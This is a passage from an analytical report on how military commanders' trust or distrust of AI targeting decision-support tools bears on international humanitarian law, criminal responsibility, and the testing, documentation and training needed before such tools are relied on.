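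Maximum precision raised trust to 0.70, compared with 0.59 for moderate precision. The number of civilian deaths mattered far more, with the highest toll lowering average trust to 0.47, which was 0.31 below the level for the lowest toll. Most averages were above the midpoint of the scale, though Lushenko (2024) had stressed in *Trust but verify* that service members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a near-peer adversary.

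The survey does not show whether trust depends on the type of conflict, because every scenario involved a peer adversary. Lushenko recommends that other researchers vary the type of conflict. He cites a 2019 study by Macdonald and Schneider, which found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when friendly troops were under fire. That suggests that combat conditions affect whether soldiers accept a tool, but choosing between aircraft is very different from trusting a tool's label on a warehouse.

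Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The officers in his study seem to have rated something broader. International regulation raised their trust by about 0.09 over no regulation, almost as much as the 0.11 gain from moderate to maximum precision. A treaty may encourage better testing, but it doesn't make a given program more accurate. The officers may have been rating whether they approved of the use, or whether they would share the blame if it went wrong.

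Officers may also support using tools they don't trust, as Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. An army could therefore wrongly conclude that officers who are willing to use a tool think it works.

### What else raises or lowers trust?

Confident wording can make people rely more on advice that is no better. In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, although the adviser was wrong equally often in both cases. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' greater reliance on the "well-tested" adviser as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and preferring a tested adviser is ordinarily sensible. But a supplier that exaggerates its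 testing could influence careful officers in the same way.

Familiarity with AI can raise or lower trust in it. The nine-country results suggest that a little experience with AI makes people too trusting and that more experience may correct this. Lushenko cites research showing that people often start with high trust in AI and lose it as they see errors.

Recent errors are a noisy guide to a tool's reliability, however. Suppose one in ten of a tool's outputs is wrong and two officers each check ten outputs. Each has a 35% chance of seeing no errors and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. One officer might therefore call the tool flawless while the other calls it useless, even though they used the same version in the same week. Their experience is even less informative if nobody investigates the strikes afterwards, because most errors then go unseen.

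Rank made only a limited difference in Lushenko's survey, but all of his respondents were fairly senior, so a lieutenant might answer differently. Rank may matter more through the example senior officers set. Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI because they have watched others use it, and that leaders shape what their subordinates adopt. If a general praises a tool at the morning briefing, a captain may keep her doubts to herself, and the general may take her silence for agreement.

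Time pressure probably matters too, but these experiments don't isolate its effect. Horowitz and Kahn found that harder tasks changed how people used advice, but the harder rounds also hid parts of the aircraft. Haste may lead an officer to accept whatever is on the screen, or to act on what she already fears. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of the airliner as civilian. The Navy's inquiry found that the crew had misread the data, which isn't the same as distrusting it.

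### Treating the tool like a working dog

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers think of themselves as handlers of AI systems, like the handlers of military dogs. A handler can't see inside a dog's mind and knows that it may disobey, but she trusts it because she has worked with it for months and has a sense of when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that this kind of familiarity matters more than transparency, since people trust one another without reading each other's thoughts.

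The proposal rests on a distinction the researchers Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman draw between performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system that finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them almost perfectly, but takes no account of nearby civilians, could deserve an officer's performance trust but not their moral trust. Another system might strike less often because its designers built in restraint. Wood thinks it is a mistake to ask which system is more trustworthy overall, because the answer depends on what the mission requires.

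Wood would have handlers work with a system from its training onwards. Simply buying a finished system would be like buying a trained dog and expecting it to obey a stranger. During training, handlers would learn what data the engineers used, watch the system's mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions suited its use and halt a strike if the danger to civilians was too great. After a failure, they would help technicians find the cause and have some say in retraining.

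The emphasis on learning how a tool fails is valuable. An officer who spends a week trying to make the vehicle-recognition model mistake farm machinery for launchers will know far more about its weaknesses than one who has only read its average accuracy. Wood also makes a particular person responsible for deciding when not to use the tool, so people are less likely to assume someone else has checked.

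Wood concedes several weaknesses in the analogy. A single fault can spread through many networked systems at once, while one frightened dog affects only its own team. Machines also fail for different reasons than dogs do, such as bad training data or enemy electronic interference, so a handler has to watch for different signs. Soldiers can also become too attached to their machines. Wood recalls a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot that was meant to keep soldiers out of danger.

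Wood's most damaging concession is in a footnote, which accepts that people who trust an animal because they know it well may not find its behaviour easier to predict. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but they aren't always better at predicting what the animals will do. Similarly, months of daily use might give an officer a strong feeling that she understands a piece of software while barely improving her ability to spot its mistakes.

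Decision support makes this problem worse because feedback is poor. A dog handler sees at once when the dog bites the wrong person, but a targeting officer may never learn that a building she approved as a target was a home. A score on a screen also lacks the cues a handler gets from a growl or a lowered tail. After a software update, the tool may behave differently under the same name, so the officer's experience with it may no longer apply. Wood describes the proposal as a sketch and cites no trial in which handlers caught more errors than ordinary users.

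Moral trust is also an awkward concept to apply to software. Wood acknowledges that an AI probably can't be sincere and that calling it ethical is a little strained. If a tool recommends restraint, the credit belongs to the people who designed it to do so, and those who set its threshold can quickly undo that work. A commander who wants to know whether moral trust is warranted should therefore ask who chose the settings and what they were trying to achieve.

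### How much is a commander's confidence or doubt worth?

None of these studies observed commanders making decisions in combat. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review, 20 used novices. The cadets sorted pictures of aircraft without risk to anyone, and the Israeli personnel knew that no bomb would fall. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey couldn't reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. The studies are good evidence against the claim that soldiers always defer to machines, but they can't show how often a particular commander is right to trust a particular tool.

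A commander's confidence or doubt is evidence about whether an output is right only if she tends to be more doubtful when the tool is wrong. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 target nominations, of which 100 are wrong. The table compares four hypothetical officers who review them.

| Officer | Wrong nominations she doubts | Right nominations she doubts | Error rate when she doubts | Error rate when she doesn't |
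|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Moody | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Suspicious of nearly everything | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| Rarely doubtful | 10% | 1% | 53% | 9% |

The moody officer's feelings add no information, because she is as likely to doubt a right nomination as a wrong one. A nomination that the suspicious officer doubts is hardly more likely than average to be wrong, but her rare approval is useful evidence that a nomination is right. When the officer who seldom doubts approves a nomination, that is very little evidence that it is right, but more than half of the nominations she questions are wrong. A headquarters that overruled her because she "usually likes the tool" would be ignoring its best warning.

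To learn which of the four an officer resembles, her headquarters would have to record her judgements before anyone investigated the targets and compare them with what the investigations found, because nobody can tell from her tone of voice. Without such a record, her general confidence in a tool deserves little weight, since it may come from a supplier's claims, a superior's enthusiasm or a run of lucky outputs. The tool's error rate in similar conditions is much better evidence of whether to rely on it.

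A commander's doubt about the tool deserves more weight when she can say what caused it. If she has seen the tool label two combine harvesters as rocket launchers, she has reason to doubt its label on the next farm vehicle, even if she is a poor judge of software in general. A vague unease is weaker evidence, though it may reflect something she noticed and can't yet describe. If the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, one more photograph might be enough to find out what she noticed.

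## Does the law bar commanders from using tools they do not trust?

No rule of IHL requires commanders to trust a tool before using it. Neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute, which defines the war crimes the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try, mentions confidence in equipment. No court or major military manual appears to have treated distrust as a bar to use. Courts have had little chance to do so. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

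Trust would also make a poor legal test. RUSI's *Trust in AI* points out that trust doesn't depend only on a technology's performance and reliability, so two commanders with the same tool and the same test results may trust it to different degrees. If legality depended on trust, the more trusting commander would have more freedom to attack.

Distrust can still restrict a commander indirectly. She usually has a reason for it, and that reason may affect whether she can lawfully attack a target the tool has proposed. Few lawyers discuss this, because most who write about the psychology of these tools worry about too much trust. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, comes close to doing so when he distinguishes operators who had no reason to doubt a machine's choice of target from those who foresaw a possible error and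 had reasons to be more careful. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, suggest that an operator's liability may depend on whether reliance was justified given the tool's known limitations. Both works are about criminal responsibility, so any account of how distrust affects a commander's ordinary duties under the Protocol is an inference from general rules.

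### From a doubt to a cancelled attack

Suppose the officer who saw the vehicle-recognition model mistake two combine harvesters for rocket launchers returns the next day, and the model labels a large vehicle under a tarpaulin in a farmyard as a launcher.

Under the Galić test, a court would ask what a reasonable commander with her information would have concluded, and she now knows about the harvesters. That knowledge counts heavily against this label, because one would expect to find a harvester in a farmyard, but it would count much less against a label on a radar mast at an airfield. A colleague who has just come on shift and never heard about the harvesters is in a better legal position, unless a competent officer would have read the log.

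An output can also be implausible in itself. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Coco recalls that Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, correctly judged it a false alarm. Petrov later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. He had good reason to doubt the report without knowing what had gone wrong in the system. A commander would also have good reason to doubt a tool that reported forty launchers in a village of ten houses. An article in JUSTICE, published by the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise such anomalies.

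A known fault also affects which checks the officer has to make. If one weighs a check's benefit to civilians against its military burden, as Wolf does, the fault raises the benefit and leaves the burden unchanged, so a second photograph that was optional before the fault was known may become compulsory. Lawyers who reject this weighing and ask only whether a check is practicable would say that she had to take the photograph even without the fault. On either view, the check should address the cause of the doubt. Running the same model on the same image again would probably repeat the mistake, whereas a soldier with binoculars on the road might resolve the doubt.

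If the doubt remains, the Protocol's presumptions may protect the target. They would protect a person, but lawyers could dispute whether an unidentified vehicle is an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes. Either way, the officer must still do everything feasible to verify that the vehicle is a military objective, and a label she has good reason to disbelieve is weak evidence that it is.

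The doubt may also arise after she has approved the attack. Suppose that ten minutes before the aircraft arrives, the engineers report that the latest software update makes the tool confuse harvesters with launchers. Article 57(2)(b) requires her to cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military. The engineers' report doesn't make that apparent, because the vehicle may still be a launcher. A literal reading of the article might therefore allow the attack to go ahead.

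That reading seems too narrow. She approved the attack because of a label she can no longer rely on, and she has ten minutes to call the pilot. Bruun and colleagues record a view from the UN talks that such judgements must be made reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid. News about the tool can make an approval out of date, just as news about the target can. The duties of constant care and verification therefore probably require her to suspend the attack until somebody has looked again, though no court has decided the point.

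### Honest belief and reasonable belief

A commander can honestly believe that a target is military even if that belief is unreasonable. A belief is reasonable if a competent commander with the same information could hold it. Under the Galić test, whether she may attack depends on whether her belief is reasonable. Honesty also matters, because the US *Law of War Manual* requires commanders to make such decisions in good faith, and criminal courts look mainly at what the accused actually intended and knew. The table shows how honesty and reasonableness probably combine when the target turns out to be civilian.

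| | A reasonable commander would have believed the target was military | A reasonable commander would not have believed it |
|---|---|---|
| She believed it | Probably lawful, if she took the required precautions | A breach of IHL, but perhaps not a crime |
| She did not believe it | Bad faith, and possibly a crime | A breach of IHL, and possibly a crime |

Scharf and Bazzy ask whether relying on faulty AI-generated intelligence is a "reasonable mistake of fact". Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, however, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it negates the required mental element, whether or not the mistake was reasonable. Reasonableness still matters as evidence, because judges are unlikely to accept that an experienced officer honestly believed a tool that had been wrong all week.

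It is probably rare for a commander to disbelieve a file that would satisfy everyone else. If she has a reason, such as having seen children at the building that morning, that reason is part of her information and may change what a reasonable commander would conclude. If she has only a hunch, she can wait or choose another target, because IHL never requires an attack.

### Four cases

No court has considered the cases below, and the results are inferences from the rules on attacks.

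| Case | Grounds for distrust | Role of the output | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty tool nominates a target and there is no other evidence | Good | The only evidence | She may not attack |
| A faulty tool nominates a target and an independent source confirms it | Good | A clue, or nothing | She may attack if the evidence as a whole is strong enough |
| A well-tested tool nominates a target and she dislikes software | None | Main evidence | Her dislike makes no legal difference |
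| A tool she distrusts warns of civilians | Good or none | A reason to hold back | She must take the warning into account and make any feasible check |

Suppose an officer's targeting tool labels a vehicle under a tarpaulin as a launcher, and she has no other evidence about it. Patrols have already checked ten vehicles with that label and found six harvesters and four launchers. The vehicle is therefore more likely to be a harvester, and she may not attack it on the strength of the label, even if she has no time to check it. The law restricts what she does with the tool's output, but she may still keep the tool switched on and send patrols wherever it reports a launcher. Finding a launcher in four of ten checks is a good result for a patrol.

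If a drone operator sees soldiers loading rockets onto a vehicle that the tool has labelled a launcher, that can justify the attack by itself, and the officer's distrust of the tool no longer matters. More often the confirmation is imperfect. Suppose the tool has labelled 100 vehicles as launchers, but 60 of them are harvesters. An observer who checks each one recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 2% of harvesters for launchers. He would confirm 38 launchers and about one harvester, so about 97% of the vehicles he confirms would be launchers.

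The observer has to form his own view, though. If he sees the tool's labels first and then accepts half of the harvesters as launchers, he confirms 38 launchers and 30 harvesters. Only 56% of the confirmed vehicles are launchers, although the file still shows two sources in agreement.

Ignoring the distrusted label completely would also be a mistake. If only one farm vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the same careful observer checking vehicles at random would be right about only a third of those he called launchers. The tool's poor label is useful because it raised the share of launchers among the vehicles he checked from 1% to 40%. A commander may therefore combine a weak clue with a strong one, if she weighs each according to its record of accuracy.

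Suppose a tool has performed very well in tests on local vehicles, and a recent image shows nothing to contradict its assessment of a particular vehicle. The commander distrusts it because she distrusts all software. Her distrust is not evidence about the vehicle. If the evidence would satisfy a reasonable commander, she may attack, and she may also ask for another image to reassure herself. But the tool counts as well-tested only if it did well in similar conditions. Earlier tests of the Patriot missile system had shown it misclassifying aircraft, so crews who knew the results would have had better grounds for distrust than crews who knew only that the Army had tested it.

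**A distrusted tool that warns of civilians.** The commander now wants to bomb the warehouse, but software that monitors electricity use warns that people are living there. She thinks the software is useless. According to an article in the Wavell Room, a British defence website, IHL obliges commanders to base decisions about attacks on information. Several states declared when they joined the Protocol that this means information from all sources reasonably available at the time. She can't ignore a source just because she dislikes it, but she may give it little weight if she has good grounds.

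The warning's value depends on how often the tool gives one for an empty building. Suppose 20 of every 100 such warehouses have people in them at night.

| Tool | Occupied buildings with a warning | Empty buildings with a warning | Chance that people are inside after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns for 90% of occupied and 10% of empty buildings | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Warns for 90% of occupied and 80% of empty buildings | 18 | 64 | 22% |

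The second tool's warning hardly changes the odds, and the commander would be right to say so. But she already knew that one warehouse in five has people inside, which is a reason to check even if she dismisses the warning.

A tool can be too unreliable to justify an attack but reliable enough that its warnings must be checked, because a wrong target label can kill a farmer, while a wrong warning usually means a delay or a missed opportunity. If a commander accepts a tool's target nominations all week and calls it useless only when it reports a family, she will need to explain why she treated the two differently. She may have a good reason, such as test results showing that the tool recognises lorries well and people badly.

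### When a superior orders her to use the tool

A commander may have no choice about the software in her headquarters. An order to use a tool is usually lawful, because she can obey it by running the tool, reading the output and then making her own checks. But an order to approve every target above a certain score, without looking at anything else, requires her to skip feasible checks. If she knows that many people with such scores are civilians, obeying the order means attacking people she has no reasonable grounds to believe are fighters.

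Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a subordinate who commits a war crime under orders escapes responsibility only if she was legally obliged to obey the order, she didn't know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Well-founded distrust of a tool weakens this defence, because an officer who has repeatedly seen the tool fail is much more likely to realise that approving its list without checks is unlawful than one who believes it is accurate. Under the ICTY's stricter statute, superior orders could reduce a sentence but not excuse the crime. National law may give soldiers more grounds to refuse orders. In Germany, for example, an order isn't binding if it violates human dignity or serves no military purpose.

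Refusing may be difficult in practice. Coco notes that people may be even more reluctant to contradict a system when they work in a strict hierarchy and know how much the armed forces have spent on it. Bo cites legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's term "forced errors" for human mistakes that earlier decisions in a system made inevitable. An officer whose orders allow her 20 seconds for each target may make many such errors.

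Her superior remains responsible for the order. A planner who forbids checks is one of "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and has the same duty to verify as the officer at the screen. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders may also be criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A subordinate's report that a tool keeps marking harvesters would help show that a superior had been warned.

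Scharf and Bazzy go further and would treat the tool itself as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to monitor it, seek out information about its faults and avoid accepting its recommendations blindly, much as they must not rely unreasonably on assurances from their staff. Scharf and Bazzy would extend this responsibility to developers and procurement officers. This is sensible practical advice, but it is a doubtful reading of Article 28, because the article makes superiors responsible for crimes their subordinates commit, and software cannot commit a crime. Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that software lacks agency and intent.

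### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

To convict a commander of a war crime, the prosecution has to prove what she intended or knew. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes a "responsibility gap" that arises because, when a person relies on an algorithm, there may be no human with the mental state the crime requires. With decision support, a person orders the attack, so it is clear who acted. The dispute is about what she intended or knew, and her distrust of the tool is evidence of that.

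Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets a high standard, requiring both intent and knowledge unless another rule applies. Knowledge means being aware of the relevant fact or realising that the result will follow in the normal course of events. For the crime of attacking civilians, the accused must also have intended civilians to be the object of the attack. Coco concludes that an operator who fails to recognise a machine's mistake will probably lack both the knowledge and the intent.

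A commander who distrusts the tool is in more danger of conviction, but suspecting that a civilian is present doesn't amount to knowing it. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the vehicle is a harvester with a farmer inside, she doesn't know that he is there and may hope that he isn't. In a 2009 decision in the Jean-Pierre Bemba case, ICC judges held that awareness of a consequence must be close to certainty. They excluded *dolus eventualis*, a concept from civil-law countries that covers a person who foresees a harmful result, doesn't want it, and goes ahead anyway.

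One way for prosecutors to narrow this gap is to show that the attack was indiscriminate. ICC judges in the Katanga and Ntaganda cases treated this as evidence that the accused intended to attack civilians, although the accused must at least have known that civilians were present. If a commander says her tool is no better than a coin toss but uses it to bomb forty farmyards that she knows are inhabited, judges might infer that she meant to attack whoever was there.

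Another proposal, from the legal scholar Tim McFarland, would let courts count "wilful blindness" as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind when she realises that something is very probably true and deliberately avoids finding out so that she can later deny knowing it. For example, a commander might cancel a drone flight because it might show children at the warehouse. But Coco found no ICC case law that accepts this reading, and judges who accepted it might still find that the commander had not intended to attack civilians.

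Proving that a disproportionate attack was a crime is harder still. The Rome Statute requires that the accused knew the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive", and a footnote in the ICC's Elements of Crimes requires her to have made that value judgement herself. Coco argues that a person affected by automation bias will probably not have made it. A commander who distrusts a low casualty estimate may have made it. If she attacks after writing that she expects forty deaths and that one motorcycle isn't worth it, the software's estimate of two deaths will not help her much.

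The ICTY used a broader standard that included recklessness for attacks on civilians. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which Coco quotes, describes a reckless person as one who "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". This description could fit the commander who sees a 30% chance of killing a farmer and attacks without making a feasible check. The table compares the two standards for the crime of attacking civilians when the target turns out to be civilian.

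| State of mind | Rome Statute | Yugoslavia tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| She had no reason to doubt the output | No crime | No crime |
| She should have doubted it but never thought about it | No crime | Probably no crime, since negligence is not enough |
| She suspected that the target was civilian and attacked anyway | Probably no crime, unless she was almost certain | Probably a crime |
| She knew that the target was civilian | A crime | A crime |

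Well-founded distrust therefore matters most in the third row. The court that hears the case also matters. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the Rome Statute, but the ICC can try their nationals for crimes on a member's territory. The ICTY has closed, but national courts may apply the broader standard under their own law.

Recklessness isn't easy to prove either. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarizes an earlier article by Bo, explains that people who work with autonomous systems would often lack even these lower forms of intent, partly because the systems change the conditions in which they think and decide. A commander who has named a specific fault and attacks anyway would probably be an exception.

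Bo also discusses a remark by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller about a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller writes that the soldier who fired it is not criminally responsible as long as he "did not suspect that it might malfunction". A soldier who did suspect this is not necessarily guilty, because every weapon malfunctions occasionally and most soldiers know it. A court would need to know how likely the soldier thought the malfunction was, what harm he expected from it, and whether he could have done anything to prevent it.

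Scharf and Bazzy propose treating people who knowingly rely on dangerous tools as accessories. They draw on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes committed in an attack on the village of Bogoro, for which he supplied weapons. They argue that an operator who knowingly uses a risky AI tool likewise contributes to the crimes of a "digital co-perpetrator". The comparison is weak because Katanga helped people who shared a criminal purpose, and software has no purpose of its own. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. The argument would work better against an officer who knowingly gave a faulty target list to people who meant to attack civilians.

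### What a written doubt can prove

ICC judges may infer intent and knowledge from the facts and circumstances, so what a commander wrote before an attack can be important evidence. Suppose she wrote to a colleague that the tool had mistaken three harvesters for military vehicles that week, and that she wouldn't believe it about anything on a farm. If she mistakenly bombed a farmyard an hour later, relying only on the tool, the message would show that she had foreseen the mistake. If she had first asked for another image and seen rockets on the vehicle, the message would show that she had been careful.

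The weight of an officer's recorded doubts also depends on how specific they are. A general complaint that "the AI is rubbish" is weak evidence of what she believed about one vehicle. A note that the tool's data for a certain street are two years old is much stronger evidence, because it identifies what she should have checked there. Such records may become more valuable as tools become harder to explain, because investigators may learn more from the officer's messages than from the software. The article in JUSTICE warns that investigations may suffer when a system provides no comprehensible account of how it reached a result.

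Officers may respond by keeping their doubts to themselves. If a rule punishes people only for what they knew, they benefit from not asking, and Scharf and Bazzy fear that developers and operators will therefore avoid learning how their systems work. Ignorance is a weaker defence under the Galić test, because the test covers information that a commander should reasonably have used. A commander's state may therefore have breached IHL even if she committed no crime. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* bases the state's responsibility on the commander's decision to authorise the weapon, but says the legal effect of mistakes under IHL is unclear.

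Written doubts could also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. Bo cites research on air accidents which found that people kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The lieutenant who reported the harvesters could likewise be blamed if investigators find her name on the only written warning and overlook the superiors who ignored it. In a fair inquiry, investigators would ask who received the warning and had the power to act on it.

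### Must a commander use a better tool that she distrusts?

Distrust may lead a commander to reject a tool that would have protected civilians. Suppose analysts working alone wrongly identify 8 of every 100 buildings as military, while analysts using a new tool wrongly identify 3. Over 200 attacks, leaving the tool off would mean 16 mistaken strikes instead of 6. If the commander refuses to use it because she dislikes software, has she broken the law?

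Lawyers had a similar debate about precision-guided munitions, which steer themselves or are steered towards a target, after the United States and its allies used them in Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999. Those who favoured a duty to use them relied on Article 57, which requires commanders to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons. Using a guided bomb that is already in stock is plainly feasible. If an unguided bomb would probably hit the houses next to a target in a town, the commander has to use the guided one or find another way to protect the people in those houses.

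Opponents pointed out that the Protocol doesn't name any technology that states must buy or use. They also worried that a general duty would unfairly impose stricter rules on rich armed forces than on poor ones, and might discourage states from buying better weapons. Guided bombs were also expensive and scarce, so a commander might need to save them for harder targets. They weren't always better, because cloud could block a laser and an accurate bomb could still be aimed at the wrong building, as happened at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

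Both sides can largely accept a narrower duty that depends on the attack. Suppose a force has 100 guided bombs and 300 targets, of which 80 are in towns. It can't be required to use guided bombs on all 300, but it would struggle to justify using them on empty airfields while dropping unguided bombs on the targets in towns. In *Know Your Enemy*, Marchant (2019) writes that scholars largely agree about precision weapons, and she uses their discussion to study how technology affects the standard of intelligence commanders need. She argues that this standard has tightened over two decades but has not become a clear rule that every state can meet.

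The case for a duty to use a tool is in some ways stronger for decision support than for bombs. A commander can run a program on one building and still have it for the next, so can't claim to be saving it for later, although computing power and analysts' time may be scarce. The committee on NATO's 1999 campaign described a duty to use available technical means, which also seems to cover a tool that is already in the headquarters, works well in the area and takes two minutes.

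But the committee also left commanders some discretion over which resources to use and how. And the advantage of a targeting tool is much harder to show than that of a guided bomb. Engineers can drop two kinds of bomb on a range and measure how far each lands from the target. To assess a targeting tool, they need to know how often people working without it make mistakes in the same conditions, and Bo points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Most headquarters don't have figures like the 8 and 3 in the example.

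A tool may also make people worse at noticing its mistakes. Coco describes experiments in which people helped by a machine did better than people without it when the machine worked, but worse when it was wrong. A tool that improves results on average can therefore cause mistakes that analysts alone would have avoided. If those mistakes mainly involve one kind of building, such as clinics, the commander may have good grounds for refusing to use the tool on such buildings.

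The most defensible inference from Article 57 is that a commander may have to use a tool if it is available, has done better than the alternatives in similar conditions, and would protect civilians without an unreasonable military disadvantage. A known fault would excuse her from this duty if it removed the tool's advantage for that target, but unfounded distrust would not. She could also comply without the tool, for instance by giving a second team of analysts enough time to match its results.

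The duty is easiest to defend when the tool only adds a check. Suppose her analysts have finished reviewing the warehouse, and a program that has often found overlooked residents could search the file in two minutes. She doesn't have to trust its output or let it choose the target. If it finds nothing, her staff's evidence still has to justify the attack. But it might show that someone upstairs has been charging a phone every night, which her analysts missed.

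## What must be in place before a commander relies on the tool?

A commander can't establish a tool's reliability from her own experience with it, because she sees too few outputs and often never learns which ones were right. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the targets the tool flags are wrong, her patrols would need to check about 300 of them and find no errors. That result would hold for only one type of target in one setting, so covering eight types of target in three settings would take about 7,200 checks.

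Few headquarters could collect that many during a campaign. The commander also can't inspect training data that belong to the supplier or hire engineers to test the next version. Her ministry and armed service can do these things, and they have to do most of them before she arrives.

### Tests and stated limits

Testers should try the tool in conditions like those of the coming operation, with the same cameras, weather and mix of vehicles. Otherwise an officer may trust a model in woodland because it did well in the desert. They should also test the staff together with the software, because a test of the model alone can't show how often reviewers will accept its mistakes. For example, they could have a targeting cell use the tool to review files that include wrong flags, working at the usual pace and near the end of a shift. A second cell would review the same files without the tool. The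 comparison would show whether analysts protect civilians better with the tool than without it.

Testers should also report errors separately for each type of target and setting, because an average can hide a dangerous fault. Suppose they run two versions of a tool on 950 civilian lorries and 50 ambulances. The old version wrongly marks 10 lorries and no ambulances as military transporters, while the new one marks 3 lorries and 4 ambulances. The overall error rate falls from 1% to 0.7%, but the new version wrongly marks 8% of the ambulances, which have special protection under IHL. With only 50 ambulances in the test, the true rate could be from about 2% to 19%, so the testers should test the new version on more ambulances before anyone installs it.

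The permitted uses should fit on one page that a duty officer can read before a shift. Without such a page, staff may extend the tool to new jobs, as US forces did when they began using Project Maven's video analysis for targeting. They may also assume that the tool performs checks it doesn't. Staff reportedly relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, and a line listing the checks it didn't perform might have helped them.

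For the model that flagged the lorries beside the warehouse, the page might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tool | Vehicle-recognition model, version 3.2. This page expires when anyone changes the model or its threshold. |
| Permitted use | Flagging possible drone transporters for an analyst to examine |
| Forbidden uses | Marking people, estimating who is inside a building, cueing a weapon, or serving as the only evidence for an attack |
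| Tested conditions | Open farmland, daylight, dry weather, drone images less than 24 hours old |
| Test results | Found 270 of 300 transporters (90%); wrongly marked 30 of 3,000 civilian lorries (1%) |
| What to expect | Where one lorry in fifty is a transporter, about 35% of flags will be civilian lorries |
| Known failures | Combine harvesters and vehicles under tarpaulins |
| Not tested | Towns, snow, night images, enemy decoys |
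| Review | A trained analyst spends at least ten minutes on each flag and consults a source that does not depend on the model |
| Weekly check | Run the model on 500 local lorries known to be civilian, and suspend its use if it marks more than 10 |
| Authority | Any reviewer may reject a flag, and the duty officer may switch the tool off |

The weekly check has about a 1% chance of suspending a tool that still performs as it did in the test, but it would almost certainly suspend one whose false-positive rate had risen to 5%.

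This page would already affect the commander's decision about the warehouse. The testers worked in open farmland, so their figures may not hold for a building at the edge of a town. The forecast that only a watchman will be inside at 02:00 also needs its own tests and page, because a tool that recognises lorries well may still predict poorly who will be in a building at night.

Staff under pressure may forget a written limit. Engineers can build some limits into the software, for example by making it withhold flags on images more than a day old.

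### Training, time, authority and records

Training should prevent staff from accepting or ignoring the tool's output by default. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that service members need to recognise when delegating a decision to a machine may be inappropriate. A lecture is unlikely to teach them that. Reviewers need to practise on files from the tool they will use, including examples of its typical mistakes, and see the right answers afterwards. They need more practice whenever an update changes how the tool fails.

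The number of reviewers should limit the number of nominations. Suppose each review takes ten minutes and each reviewer can spend six hours of a shift on reviews. Two reviewers can then handle 72 nominations, 36 each. If the tool produces 120, the headquarters can add two reviewers or leave 48 nominations in the queue. If it does neither, the average review will drop to six minutes, even though no one has decided that six minutes is enough.

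Reviewers also need authority to refuse the output, or their approval becomes a formality. A headquarters can weaken that authority by accident. If approving a nomination takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation to a colonel, tired staff will probably approve more nominations. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove that incentive to approve.

Good records help investigators find out what went wrong and can help the next shift avoid repeating it. Staff should record the tool's version, the data it used, its score and threshold, what the reviewer saw and did, and what anyone later learned about the target. If they keep only the final target file, investigators may be unable to tell whether the software, the data or the reviewer failed. Staff should also keep the nominations they rejected, which will include many of the tool's mistakes. They should investigate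 a random sample of strikes too, because an army that investigates only after complaints will miss errors in places where survivors have nobody to complain to.

A correction must also reach the file that other people use. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site reportedly never did. The Straits Times reports that several targeting experts hope software can help, for instance by comparing target files with public websites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

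### Which official policies cover decision support?

The best-known American policy, Directive 3000.09, was written for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, not for software that proposes targets. The Pentagon last updated it in 2023. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in an archive of AI policies, the directive requires testing and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats described that phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how forces use the weapon.

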